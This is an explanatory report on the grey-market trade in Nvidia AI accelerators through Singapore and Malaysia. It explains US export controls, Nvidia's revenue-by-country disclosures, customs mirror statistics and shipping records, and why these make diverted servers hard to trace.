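# Grey-market trade in AI accelerators through Southeast Asia: tracing where the equipment ends up

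## Accelerators, export controls and the grey market

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful accelerators to China. Resellers in Southeast Asia, chiefly in Singapore and Malaysia, trade in these chips. Much of that trade is lawful, but prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have brought criminal cases over some of the rest. Consignments are hard to trace because the company that pays for a server may be in one country, the warehouse that receives it in a second, and the people who use it in a third.

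### The chip and the server

Nvidia first sold GPUs to render video game graphics. Games repeat the same simple calculation for every point on the screen, and neural networks repeat one for every connection between their units, so a chip that does thousands of these calculations at once suits both. In the *Business* section of its annual filing to American regulators, Nvidia says its GPUs have tens of thousands of computing cores. An ordinary computer's central processor has dozens.

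An accelerator needs an ordinary processor to send it work, fast links to other accelerators, a lot of electricity and cooling, so it is usually shipped inside a server. One current example is Nvidia's DGX B300, which holds eight accelerators, two Intel processors, memory, disks and network cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, it weighs 168 kg (208 kg packaged) and draws 14.5 kilowatts, far more than an office socket can supply, so its owner has to put it in a data centre. Nvidia also sells larger units, including a liquid-cooled system with 72 accelerators, and smaller ones, down to single modules that other firms build into their own systems.

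A customs entry may therefore list "servers" under the name of a server maker without mentioning Nvidia, and the number of servers does not show how many chips they contain. The accelerators can also be separated from the server. In the DGX B300, they sit in a tray that slides out on rails for servicing, so seeing a server's case does not confirm what is inside it.

### From the designer to the data centre

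Nvidia designs its chips but outsources their manufacture. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC and South Korea's Samsung produce the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products. Most of this work happens in Asia, though Nvidia is adding plants in the United States. An accelerator may therefore reach a buyer in Malaysia without passing through the United States.

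Accelerators are sold through a chain of companies. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, distinguishes direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers further along the chain. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud firms, developers of AI models and system integrators, which assemble complete installations for a client. A server maker such as Supermicro builds its own air-cooled machine around eight Nvidia accelerators. It may sell the machine straight to a data centre, or to a distributor, which supplies resellers, which supply companies too small to deal with the maker. The firm at the end of the chain runs the servers for itself or, if it is a cloud firm, rents out time on them. It often leases space, power and cooling from a data-centre operator instead of owning the building.

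Some supply chains involve a single sale, as when a large cloud company orders from Nvidia and installs the equipment on its own premises. In a long chain, each seller deals with the next buyer and relies on that buyer's word about where the equipment goes after that.

### The parties to a sale

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have terms for the parties involved in a shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which cover exports, re-exports and transfers of civilian and dual-use goods. A hypothetical order shows how far apart the parties can be.

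A server maker in Taiwan sells twenty servers to a reseller in Singapore. A leasing company in Japan pays the invoice. A carrier flies the servers to Kuala Lumpur, where a freight forwarder collects them and sends them to a data-centre operator on the Indonesian island of Batam. An Australian mining company leases the servers and runs its geological models on them from Perth.

| Party | Role | In the invented order |
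|---|---|---|
| Buyer ("purchaser" in the EAR) | Contracts to buy the goods for delivery to the ultimate consignee | Reseller, Singapore |
| Payer | Settles the invoice | Leasing company, Japan |
| Intermediate consignee | Takes possession as someone's agent, in order to pass the goods on | Freight forwarder, Malaysia |
| Ultimate consignee | Receives the goods abroad as a principal, never as a forwarder | Data-centre operator, Indonesia |
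| End user | Receives and ultimately uses the goods | Mining company, Australia |

The roles follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions for licence applications, except for the payer, which the bureau does not define separately. The money is nevertheless often the first thing an outsider can trace. One company may fill several roles, and in a simple sale the buyer, ultimate consignee and end user are the same firm. In the invented order, the billing address is in Singapore but no servers go there, which is proper as long as the exporter holds any licences the goods need.

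The definition of the end user suits a machine tool better than a server. Whoever uses a lathe has to stand beside it, but the mining company in Perth may use the servers in Batam without ever sending anyone there. The gap between recipient and user is wider still with a cloud firm, which receives the servers but rents them to tenants the server maker has never heard of. The US Bureau of Industry and Security recently turned to this gap with a rule it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

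### What the American controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on accelerators on 7 October 2022. Restating its reasons a year later, BIS (2023) wrote that it meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. It reasoned that advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which can help to design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Checks at the American border alone would do little to prevent this, since the chips are made in Asia and any buyer could resell them, so the controls apply to the goods wherever they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers* (2015) explains that a US-origin item remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) however often its owners resell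 it. The rules cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a single foreign country. They also cover certain foreign-made goods derived from American technology, which can include chips made in Taiwan. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who has never dealt with an American company may therefore need an American licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 licence requirements have also applied to advanced accelerators going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-headquartered recipients.

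### Lawful resale, breach of contract and diversion

The grey market is the resale of genuine goods outside the channels that their maker has authorised. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, uses a narrower American definition, which covers only authentic goods that were first sold abroad and then imported into the United States without the trade-mark owner's permission. In the computer trade, the seller is usually a distributor that sells surplus stock to another reseller, although distribution agreements commonly allow sales only to end users. Buyers have honest reasons to use such sellers. Nvidia's annual report mentions past manufacturing lead times of more than twelve months, and a company that needs servers this quarter may pay a premium to a seller that has them in stock.

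Resale is lawful unless it breaks a law, a licence condition or a contract. A maker ordinarily cannot use a US patent to stop it, because the US Supreme Court held in a 2017 dispute over printer cartridges that the first authorised sale, at home or abroad, ends the seller's patent rights in the item. Limits on resale may survive as contract terms, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Holds First Authorized Domestic or International Sale Exhausts U.S. Patent Rights*. Trade-mark owners keep more power over imports into the United States than patent owners do. A sale between Singapore and Malaysia raises questions under the laws of those countries, which may differ.

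Diversion is the delivery of controlled goods to a destination, user or use without a required licence. It violates the export rules regardless of what the supplier agreed to.

Suppose the Singapore reseller in the invented order drops the Batam plan and sells the twenty servers to a university in Malaysia. The resale is lawful if the reseller's contract allows it and the reseller has whatever licence the new sale requires. If the reseller had promised the server maker that only the Batam operator would get the machines, it is in breach of contract. The maker can sue for damages or refuse further orders, but the servers have still gone to a permitted user. If the reseller sends them to Shenzhen without the licence that sale requires, it has diverted them, even if it is an authorised distributor whose contract puts no limit on resale.

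So finding that a server passed through an unauthorised dealer is evidence of how it was traded, but does not show where it ended up. Nor does a false end-user statement, which is an untrue declaration to a supplier or an authority about who will hold or use the goods. Such a statement may be an offence in itself, and it is a good reason to look for the servers.

Diversion can happen without equipment crossing a border, which further complicates the search. According to Nvidia's annual report, the licence requirements since October 2023 have also covered sales to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Moving a server between two buildings in Johor, from a Malaysian firm to a Chinese firm's subsidiary, could therefore be a diversion if nobody had obtained the necessary licence.

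A controlled accelerator in China may have got there lawfully. The United States began controlling exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, so a delivery before the relevant date may have needed no licence. The US government has also licensed some later sales, and Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20 chips shipped to China under licences from August 2025. A photograph of a rack in a Chinese data centre is therefore very weak evidence of an illegal export without the chip's model, delivery date and licensing history.

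### Why the trade runs through Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia were centres of trade long before there was demand for accelerators. Many multinational companies run their Asian business from Singapore, where the regional headquarters signs contracts and pays invoices for offices and data centres elsewhere. Singapore is also one of the world's largest ports for transshipment, in which goods pass through one country on the way to another, and its airport handles high-value cargo. Malaysia has large container ports at Port Klang and Tanjung Pelepas, and a long-established electronics industry around Penang. It is normal for a shipment to arrive in either country and leave again within days, as most do.

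Free zones add to the attraction. In these areas, often beside a port or an airport, traders can store, sort or repack goods without paying import duty, so long as the goods do not enter the local market. A distributor can therefore avoid paying duty in Malaysia on stock that it will sell in Thailand. The EAR still applies in free zones, because the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to US-origin items "wherever located".

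The newest reason is that accelerators increasingly stay in the region. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they strained its land, water and electricity, and developers moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor. Industrial electricity in 2025 cost 6 to 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia, compared with 21 to 24 in Singapore (Stan, *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft invested in Johor, and so did the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba (AsiaOne, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*, 2026).

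According to Stan, Southeast Asia had 306 data centres in operation in August 2026 and 173 more in the pipeline, with over 6,000 megawatts of planned capacity in Malaysia alone, most of it in Johor. AsiaOne reports that the property consultancy JLL expects projects under construction or in planning to raise Johor's capacity eightfold, to 7,000 megawatts, which implies a present capacity of a little under 900. One megawatt can run about 69 DGX B300 servers, or about 550 accelerators, if it powers nothing else. Many of these data centres will do ordinary computing, but an order for several thousand accelerators for delivery to Johor does not look odd in itself.

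Of roughly 4,000 megawatts of announced capacity in Johor in November 2025, only about 700 were under construction. Developers had secured land and power for the rest but had not broken ground, Stan writes. Forecasts for 2031 vary so much that they cannot all be counting the same thing. Stan also cites a projection of 679 megawatts for the whole of Malaysia in that year, less than was already under construction in Johor. *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm BMI that Johor's new data centres will need about 30 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2031, or 18 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's supply, up from 6 per cent in 2026. That is an average draw of 3,400 megawatts, about half of JLL's 7,000. The gap is partly the spare capacity that every data centre keeps and probably also reflects buildings that will open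 late or never, since BMI expects grid connections to be the tightest constraint and major grid projects take five to ten years.

Most of the trade through the two countries, then, has an ordinary explanation: a regional office places an order, a carrier transfers cargo between planes, or a new data centre installs equipment. Such an explanation is more plausible for a particular shipment to Johor if the named site has a finished building with enough power to run the servers.

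## What a billing address reveals

The easiest public evidence to find about where accelerators go is the seller's own accounts. Nvidia files an annual report, the 10-K, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. Each contains a table of revenue by country. Until the autumn of 2025, Nvidia sorted sales in this table by where the customer received the invoice, and since then by where the customer has its headquarters. Neither is necessarily where the equipment was delivered, though commentators have sometimes read the table that way. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is mostly the calendar year 2024.

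### Invoices in Singapore, servers elsewhere

In fiscal 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of its $130.5 billion in revenue to customers in Singapore. That was 18 per cent of the total, more than it billed to Taiwan or China, and ten times what it had billed to Singapore two years earlier. Nvidia explains in a footnote that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that it almost always ships the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent of total revenue.

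Two per cent of $130.5 billion is $2.6 billion. Even if Nvidia billed all of its Singapore deliveries to Singapore addresses, it must have billed at least $21 billion to Singapore for products it sent to other countries. If it billed some of the Singapore deliveries elsewhere, for instance to a head office in Tokyo, the amount is larger.

Regional headquarters in Singapore routinely handle invoicing for other parts of their companies. A company with data centres in six countries will often get a better price by placing all its orders through one purchasing subsidiary there, which receives the invoices and charges the other subsidiaries their share. Nvidia then sends the invoice to Singapore and the equipment to Ohio or Frankfurt.

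The $21 billion is therefore the value of all sales in which the invoice went to Singapore and the goods went somewhere else. It includes network equipment and gaming cards as well as accelerators, because the table does not separate products by country. It also does not distinguish deliveries to American cloud companies from deliveries to front companies.

The $21 billion gap also leaves out much of any smuggling there may be. Suppose Nvidia sells accelerators to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells the finished servers to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller sends them to Shenzhen without a licence. Nvidia billed the server maker, so the sale counts under Taiwan and adds nothing to Singapore's figure. Or suppose Nvidia both bills and delivers to a Singapore company, which then diverts the goods. That sale is part of the 2 per cent delivered to Singapore, so it is also outside the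 $21 billion. Diversion could therefore rise, or even stop altogether, without the gap moving in the same direction.

### The suspicion about DeepSeek

The Singapore figure became a political issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable language model that performed close to the best American ones. Many people in Washington wondered how DeepSeek had obtained its chips. At the end of the month, Bloomberg reported that US officials were examining whether the company had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

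Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, with about 22 per cent of revenue against 42 per cent for the United States, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. TrendForce also cited Nvidia's explanation in its filing that most shipments associated with the Singapore revenue went to other places and that shipments to Singapore itself were insignificant. The revenue share had seemed to be a clue to how a Chinese company got chips that were hard to account for, because Singapore has little room for data centres and, according to technology press reports cited by TrendForce, many Chinese firms have offices there.

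Tan See Leng, Singapore's Second Minister for Trade and Industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia represented less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's overall revenue, and that these went mainly to large enterprises and the government. The rest of the revenue billed to companies in Singapore involved no shipment into the country. Eight days later, Nvidia filed its 10-K, which put the figure at less than 2 per cent, consistent with the minister's statement. On the minister's figure, deliveries in a year like fiscal 2025 would be below $1.3 billion.

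The reply refutes the argument based on Singapore's share of revenue, but it does not settle whether DeepSeek obtained restricted chips or whether any of them passed through Singapore. Both delivery figures count only what Nvidia itself ships. If Nvidia sends accelerators to a factory in Taiwan and the server maker later sends the finished servers to Singapore, the figures count a shipment to Taiwan. More accelerators may therefore arrive in Singapore than either figure suggests, and a reseller would usually handle accelerators already installed in servers.

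The inference also had a problem of scale. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 accelerators, a type that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. At an assumed $30,000 each, these would cost about $61 million. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that TrendForce described was $35.1 billion, so rounding Singapore's share to the nearest whole percentage point could hide up to $175 million, almost three times the cost of the cluster. DeepSeek may have had many more chips than it used for that one model, but a table in billions of dollars is a poor way to detect them. Rounding can hide even more in later figures, because Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was $115.8 billion, and half a percentage point of that is $579 million.

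### The customers behind the invoices

In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to Singapore, or 22 per cent of its revenue. According to its 10-Q for that quarter, over 99 per cent of the "controlled Data Center compute" revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers, both in the quarter and in the first half of the fiscal year.

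This is much better evidence than the billing total because it covers the relevant products and shows what kind of customer ordered them. It also limits how much controlled equipment customers based outside the United States can have ordered. If the whole $10.2 billion had been controlled computing equipment, their orders would have come to less than $102 million. That amount would still buy about 250 servers with eight accelerators each, at an assumed $400,000 per server.

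However, "US-based" describes the customer that placed the order, and an American cloud company may want its servers in Johor. The 99 per cent figure therefore does not rule out large deliveries to Southeast Asia, nor does it show what customers did with the equipment after delivery.

Nvidia also defines "controlled" narrowly, as products that meet the characteristics of two entries in the American control list, 3A090.a for chips and 4A090.a for computers that contain them. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China with less processing power than 3A090.a covers, appears to fall outside this definition, although exporting it to China now also requires a licence. In that quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20 products to an unrestricted customer outside China, but it did not disclose where it sent the invoice.

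### From billing location to headquarters

In its next filing, Nvidia reported revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters instead of by billing location. It argued that billing location often reflected only where a customer centralised its invoices, and that headquarters location better represents the geographic profile of its revenue. Singapore, previously the second-largest entry in the table, was no longer listed separately.

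Nvidia also recalculated earlier years in its fiscal 2026 10-K, so the fiscal 2025 figures exist in both versions, with the same total sorted differently.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | No separate line |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
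| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

Comparing the table's columns shows that Nvidia billed at least $16.2 billion of American companies' purchases to other countries. Customers with American headquarters bought $77.5 billion of products, but Nvidia billed only $61.3 billion to the United States, to customers of any nationality. The table does not identify the other countries, but Singapore is the obvious candidate for much of the sum. The equivalent minimum for the second quarter of fiscal 2026, calculated by subtracting the other two quarters from Nvidia's restated nine-month total, is $9.4 billion, close to the $10.2 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore that quarter. That fits Nvidia's statement about US-based customers, although all the numbers also come from Nvidia.

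Companies with headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong bought $25 billion of products in fiscal 2025, of which Nvidia billed at least $7.9 billion outside China. That $7.9 billion is a better starting point for an investigation than Singapore's $21 billion, because the customers are Chinese. But it doesn't measure diverted chips either, since Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence throughout that year, and it could sell gaming cards and network equipment to Chinese companies. A server maker based in Hong Kong also counts as Chinese when it buys parts for machines that it will sell in Europe.

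Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by customer headquarters is better than the old one for judging which countries' companies it depends on, but no better for locating equipment. Nvidia specifies in its 10-Q for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 that it uses the headquarters of direct customers. If a Malaysian data-centre operator buys servers from a Taiwanese maker, Nvidia's revenue from the chips in them is therefore counted under Taiwan, and if the maker is American, it is counted under the United States. In fiscal 2026 "Other", which covers every country outside the United States, Taiwan and China, accounted for $4.3 billion, or 2 per cent of revenue. Data centres in Malaysia, Japan, Germany and the Gulf almost certainly received more than that between them.

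Nvidia partly fills this gap by estimating that end customers based in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026. Its revenue of all kinds from Taiwanese customers was $42.3 billion, so the remaining 24 per cent of data-centre revenue is at most $10.2 billion. That remainder could include sales to end customers in Southeast Asia, as well as in Japan, the Gulf or Taiwan itself. Nvidia's estimate for the third quarter alone was 86 per cent, so the share varies considerably within a year. The estimate again reflects where the end customers are based, which may not be where their servers are.

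The figure for China can mislead in a different way. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's revenue from companies headquartered in China was $4.6 billion. Yet Nvidia reports that it shipped no Hopper data-centre products, which include the H20 and H200, to China that quarter, and that it had earned nothing under its new licences for the H200. These reports are consistent because a Chinese company can buy other products or take delivery in another country. Nvidia does not publish how much of the $4.6 billion came from each.

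A trend line that combines revenue by billing address with revenue by customer headquarters will be wrong, sometimes even in its direction. Nvidia billed $17.1 billion to China in fiscal 2025 and received $19.7 billion from Chinese-headquartered customers in fiscal 2026, which looks like growth of 15 per cent. Measured by headquarters in both years, revenue fell by 21 per cent, from $25 billion. For the United States, the mixed comparison gives growth of 144 per cent, and the consistent one gives 93 per cent. Singapore's sales did not collapse when Nvidia stopped reporting them separately, but there is no later figure to compare with the $23.7 billion billed there.

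Even the trade press has confused the methods. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes the change as a move away from "shipping destination", which was not the old basis. A reader who believed this would conclude that Nvidia shipped $23.7 billion of products to Singapore in fiscal 2025, about nine times the maximum implied by Nvidia's footnote.

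Everything in these tables is based on Nvidia's own records, and auditors examine its annual accounts but not its quarterly ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* relays American press reports from November 2026 that the SEC has begun an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and the Wall Street Journal could not establish its precise focus. So far it gives no particular reason to doubt the geographic figures.

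### Customs statistics as an alternative

Customs authorities record goods, so their statistics seem a better guide than invoices. Unlike company accounts, they can also be cross-checked, because two governments record the same trade. Taiwan publishes its exports of servers to Malaysia, Malaysia publishes its imports of servers from Taiwan, and the two figures should match. Economists call this comparison mirror statistics. The United Nations' Comtrade database holds both sides for most countries, although some report months later than others.

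The figures rarely match, and an invented example shows how a large gap can arise without any smuggling.

| Invented trade in servers over one year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Exports to Malaysia that Taiwan records | 1,000 |
| Goods that Malaysia classes as computer parts | −120 |
| Goods that enter a Malaysian free zone and leave for Thailand | −100 |
| Goods that leave in December and arrive in January | −30 |
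| Freight and insurance, which Malaysia adds to the value | +10 |
| Imports from Taiwan that Malaysia records | 760 |

Almost a quarter of the trade has vanished, and every server is where its papers say it is.

Product codes are the first obstacle. Customs authorities worldwide use the Harmonized System, which gives each type of goods a six-digit code. Most servers fall under 8471.50, the code for processing units, and a bare processor falls under 8542.31. A board carrying several accelerators may count as a part (8473.30) or as a separate unit of a computer (8471.80), and officials in two countries can classify the same board differently. Adding the four codes together removes some of these mismatches but brings in much unrelated trade, such as memory modules and laptop parts. None of the four codes separates an accelerator server from an ordinary one. Many countries add further digits,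 but those are not comparable across borders.

Re-exports cause larger and more systematic errors, and they matter most for the countries in this report. Under the usual statistical rules, an exporting country records the last destination it knows of, while an importing country records where the goods were made. If a distributor in Singapore imports Taiwanese servers and trucks them to Johor, Singapore records a re-export to Malaysia, but Malaysia records an import from Taiwan. The servers therefore appear in Singapore's exports to Malaysia but not in Malaysia's imports from Singapore, as if they had gone missing in transit. Import data by country of consignment, meaning the country that dispatched the goods, avoids this problem, but not every government publishes it.

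Singapore's trade statistics exclude cargo that passes through on a single transport document from origin to final destination. If the owner instead imports the cargo and sends it on with new papers, it counts twice, as an import and as a re-export. Singapore's recorded trade in servers can therefore rise because of a change in paperwork, even if the number of servers stays the same.

Some countries count goods entering a free zone as imports, while others count them only when they leave the zone for the domestic market. Before comparing two countries' import statistics, a reader has to check the accompanying notes to see which rule each country follows.

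Freight is the only explanation for the gap between import and export values that is easy to rule out for accelerators. Import values usually include transport and insurance, while export values do not, which can explain a gap of several per cent for bulky goods. But even at an assumed air-freight rate of $10 a kilogram, a packaged DGX B300 weighing 208 kg costs about $2,000 to ship, or half of one per cent of the price of a $400,000 server.

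Matching import and export figures would not show that the trade is lawful either. If a Malaysian company lawfully imports servers from Taiwan, both governments record them and the figures agree. If the company then sends the servers to China under a false description, those figures still agree. The second shipment might appear as a discrepancy between Malaysia's exports to China and China's imports, but only if someone declared the goods truthfully on one side. If both declarations give the same false description, the figures match, and if nobody declares the goods, neither country records them. Lawful re-exports can also produce a discrepancy, because China may record servers shipped from Malaysia as imports from Taiwan, where they were made.

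So the difference between two countries' figures cannot be used to estimate how many chips were diverted, which requires other methods. Customs data are more useful for spotting changes that need explaining, and value per kilogram can help. At $400,000, a packaged DGX B300 is worth about $1,900 a kilogram. An ordinary server that costs $10,000 and weighs 30 kg is worth about $330 a kilogram. If the average value per kilogram under code 8471.50 rises several times over within a few months, the shipments probably now include accelerator servers, although more expensive memory or a few misreported weights can also raise the average. An analyst can then check whether the importing country has opened enough data-centre capacity to use the servers. If it has not, the next step is to obtain the documents for individual shipments.

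## Following a shipment through resellers and transit hubs

The documents for a single shipment identify the goods, the parties and the places, unlike company accounts and trade statistics. But several firms in several countries hold these documents, and each document covers only one step. A hypothetical order shows how far a shipment can be traced with them.

In March 2026 a reseller in Singapore buys 100 servers from a server maker with a factory in Taoyuan, Taiwan. The machines resemble Nvidia's DGX B300. The order contains 800 accelerators, weighs 20.8 tonnes and costs $40 million, again assuming $400,000 per server. The reseller has already sold the servers to a data-centre operator in Johor, whose building is not quite ready. A freight forwarder flies them to Kuala Lumpur and puts them in a warehouse in the airport's free zone, and a truck is to take them to Johor in May. Under the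 EAR, the warehouse is an intermediate consignee, and the Johor operator is both ultimate consignee and end user. None of the companies has a Chinese parent, and the American licence requirement for Malaysia is still eight months away.

| Record | Who writes it | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Reseller, to the server maker; Johor operator, to the reseller | The two parties to each order |
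| End-user statement | Johor operator | Reseller, server maker |
| Commercial invoices | Server maker; reseller | The two parties to each sale, their banks, customs |
| Packing list | Factory | Reseller, forwarder, warehouse, customs |
| Air waybills | Airline; forwarder | Shipper, forwarder, airline, customs |
| Customs declarations | Brokers in Taiwan and Malaysia | The broker's client and that country's customs |
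| Warehouse receipt | Warehouse operator | Reseller, forwarder |
| Installation record | Engineers in Johor | Johor operator, sometimes the server maker |

### From purchase order to installation

The reseller's purchase order to the server maker lists the model, quantity, price, a billing address in Singapore and a delivery address at the airport warehouse. The Johor operator sent the reseller a separate order, which the server maker does not usually see because a reseller that reveals its customers may lose them to its supplier. Neither order proves that anything shipped, because buyers can cancel orders and sellers can refuse them.

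The server maker learns about Johor from the end-user statement, in which the operator declares that it will install the servers at its own site and will not re-export them without any required licence. Not every seller asks for such a statement. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, advises companies to consider requesting one when they sell or resell controlled AI technology, and to identify the end user even when the customer is American. The operator signs the statement before the factory ships the servers, so even a sincere statement cannot show that they arrived.

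The server maker issues a commercial invoice to the reseller for $40 million, and the reseller issues one to the operator for, say, $43 million. The crates never land in Singapore, so its customs authority has no import declaration to compare with either invoice.

The packing list is probably the most useful document in the file. The factory's dispatch staff use it to record the crates, their weights and often each server's serial number, which stays the same when the owner, box or carrier changes. However, that number usually identifies the server's case, and the list may omit the separate serial numbers of the removable accelerators.

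An air waybill is the carrier's receipt for the cargo and its contract to carry it. When a forwarder combines shipments, there are normally two. The master waybill, between the airline and the forwarder, lists the forwarder's Taiwan office as the shipper and its Kuala Lumpur office as the consignee, so it may not include the reseller or Johor. The house waybill, which the forwarder issues to its customer, lists the server maker and the party that is to receive the crates. Both waybills cover the journey only as far as Kuala Lumpur airport. Airline staff weigh and count the crates but take the description of their contents from the shipper.

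A broker in Taiwan files an export declaration naming Malaysia as the destination. A Malaysian broker declares the crates when they enter the free zone and again, as an import, when they leave it by truck. Customs officers open only a small share of cargo. For the rest, the declaration is the trader's own unchecked description, filed under an official reference number. The Taiwanese authority doesn't normally learn what the Malaysian broker declared. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia does not require an import licence for AI chips, so there is none to look up. It has required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025, so a lawful import can leave fewer official records than a lawful export.

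The warehouse operator counts the crates on arrival and issues a receipt, which is good evidence that 100 crates were at the airport on that date. The receipt is poor evidence of who owned them, since a warehouse takes instructions from whoever deposited the goods, and it is no evidence of their contents unless the staff opened them. The gate record gives the departing truck's number plate and load, but only a delivery note signed in Johor connects that load to the data centre.

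The engineers in Johor are the first people after the factory who have to uncrate the servers. They record each machine's serial number, its rack position and the date they switched it on. The operator keeps this record, and the server maker may receive a copy for the warranty, but customs authorities do not routinely get one. The record does not identify who uses the machine. Teoh notes that Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users, and cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia does require its cloud partners to give it some customer information.

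### Where the trail breaks

Suppose the Johor operator runs out of money in April, while the crates are in the warehouse. The reseller can sell them to a trading company in Bangkok by e-mail. The crates do not move and the new invoice stays in the reseller's files in Singapore, so customs authorities may never learn of the sale. The server maker's end-user statement still names the Johor operator, and the server maker will not find out about the change unless somebody tells it.

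Shipments that involve no sale are hard to trace through payments. If a company moves servers from its own warehouse in Malaysia to its own data centre in Thailand, export controls still apply, but its accounts may show only a freight bill. The customs invoice gives a value for the servers, but nobody pays that amount.

Warehouses repack servers for ordinary reasons, such as replacing a damaged crate or fitting network cards that a customer wants before delivery. Afterwards, the number and weights of the packages may no longer match the factory's packing list. Only the serial numbers connect the new boxes to the old ones, and only if the repackers recorded them. Repacking can also be part of an offence, as American prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

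If goods change owners and are repacked in a free zone before leaving for a third country, a warehouse or zone operator's stock ledger may be the best record of them. Customs officers can still inspect such goods, as they did at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June and October 2026.

When a shipment is split, genuine evidence about one part can mislead an inspector about the whole. Suppose 60 servers from a consignment of 100 are trucked to Johor in May, while the other 40 wait for a second hall. The operator installs the 60 and can show a visitor the delivery note, the installation record and the machines themselves. If the visitor picks ten servers from the racks and looks for their serial numbers on the packing list, all ten will be there, regardless of where the other 40 are. If the visitor instead picks ten serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those machines, the chance that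 all ten are among the 60 is about one in 230. The visitor can then ask about any missing machine, though there may be an innocent explanation.

Even a complete and genuine installation does not show where the servers will be two years later. Data centres sell old machines to pay for new ones, and the second-hand buyer is not in the server maker's file. The original papers all remain correct, and the new owner may never have seen the end-user statement.

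### Correct papers, unknown route

Suppose the reseller sold the 40 remaining servers to the Bangkok company, which sent them to China without the required licence. An investigator then visits each firm. The server maker has a purchase order, an end-user statement, an invoice and a packing list, all accurate when written. The airline has proof of delivering 100 crates to Kuala Lumpur. The warehouse released 60 crates to one truck and 40 to another, each time on the depositor's instructions. In Johor, the investigator finds 60 servers and paperwork for 60.

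The reseller's invoices show that the order went to two customers, but the reseller does not know where the equipment went after Bangkok. The Bangkok company and whoever carried the crates from there have the proof of diversion, and the server maker has never heard of either. Freight firms must act on warning signs, but they see only those in their own part of the journey.

Governments have the same difficulty. A customs service can demand papers from a warehouse on its own territory, but it generally has to ask for a purchase order held in another country. According to Teoh, the Singapore authorities said on 12 November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies. The next day Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that his country had received no formal request from Singapore or the United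 States, though it would collaborate.

For a reader with only some of the shipping documents, the best test is whether each one agrees with the next. The consignee on the house waybill should be the warehouse that issued the receipt or its customer. The crates that left the warehouse should add up to the number that arrived, and the serial numbers on the packing list should reappear on the installation record. A mismatch does not prove diversion, since a split delivery or a repacked crate can account for it, but it does show which firm to ask next. Agreement is reassuring only up to the last document, so a perfect set that ends at the warehouse is no evidence that the equipment reached Johor.

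### Thirty servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

Much about a shipment can remain unknown even after officials seize it. On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in Malaysia found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips. They announced the seizure on 28 October and valued the shipment at about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. That is about $407,000 per server, a plausible price for a machine with eight current accelerators, but the reports do not give the model.

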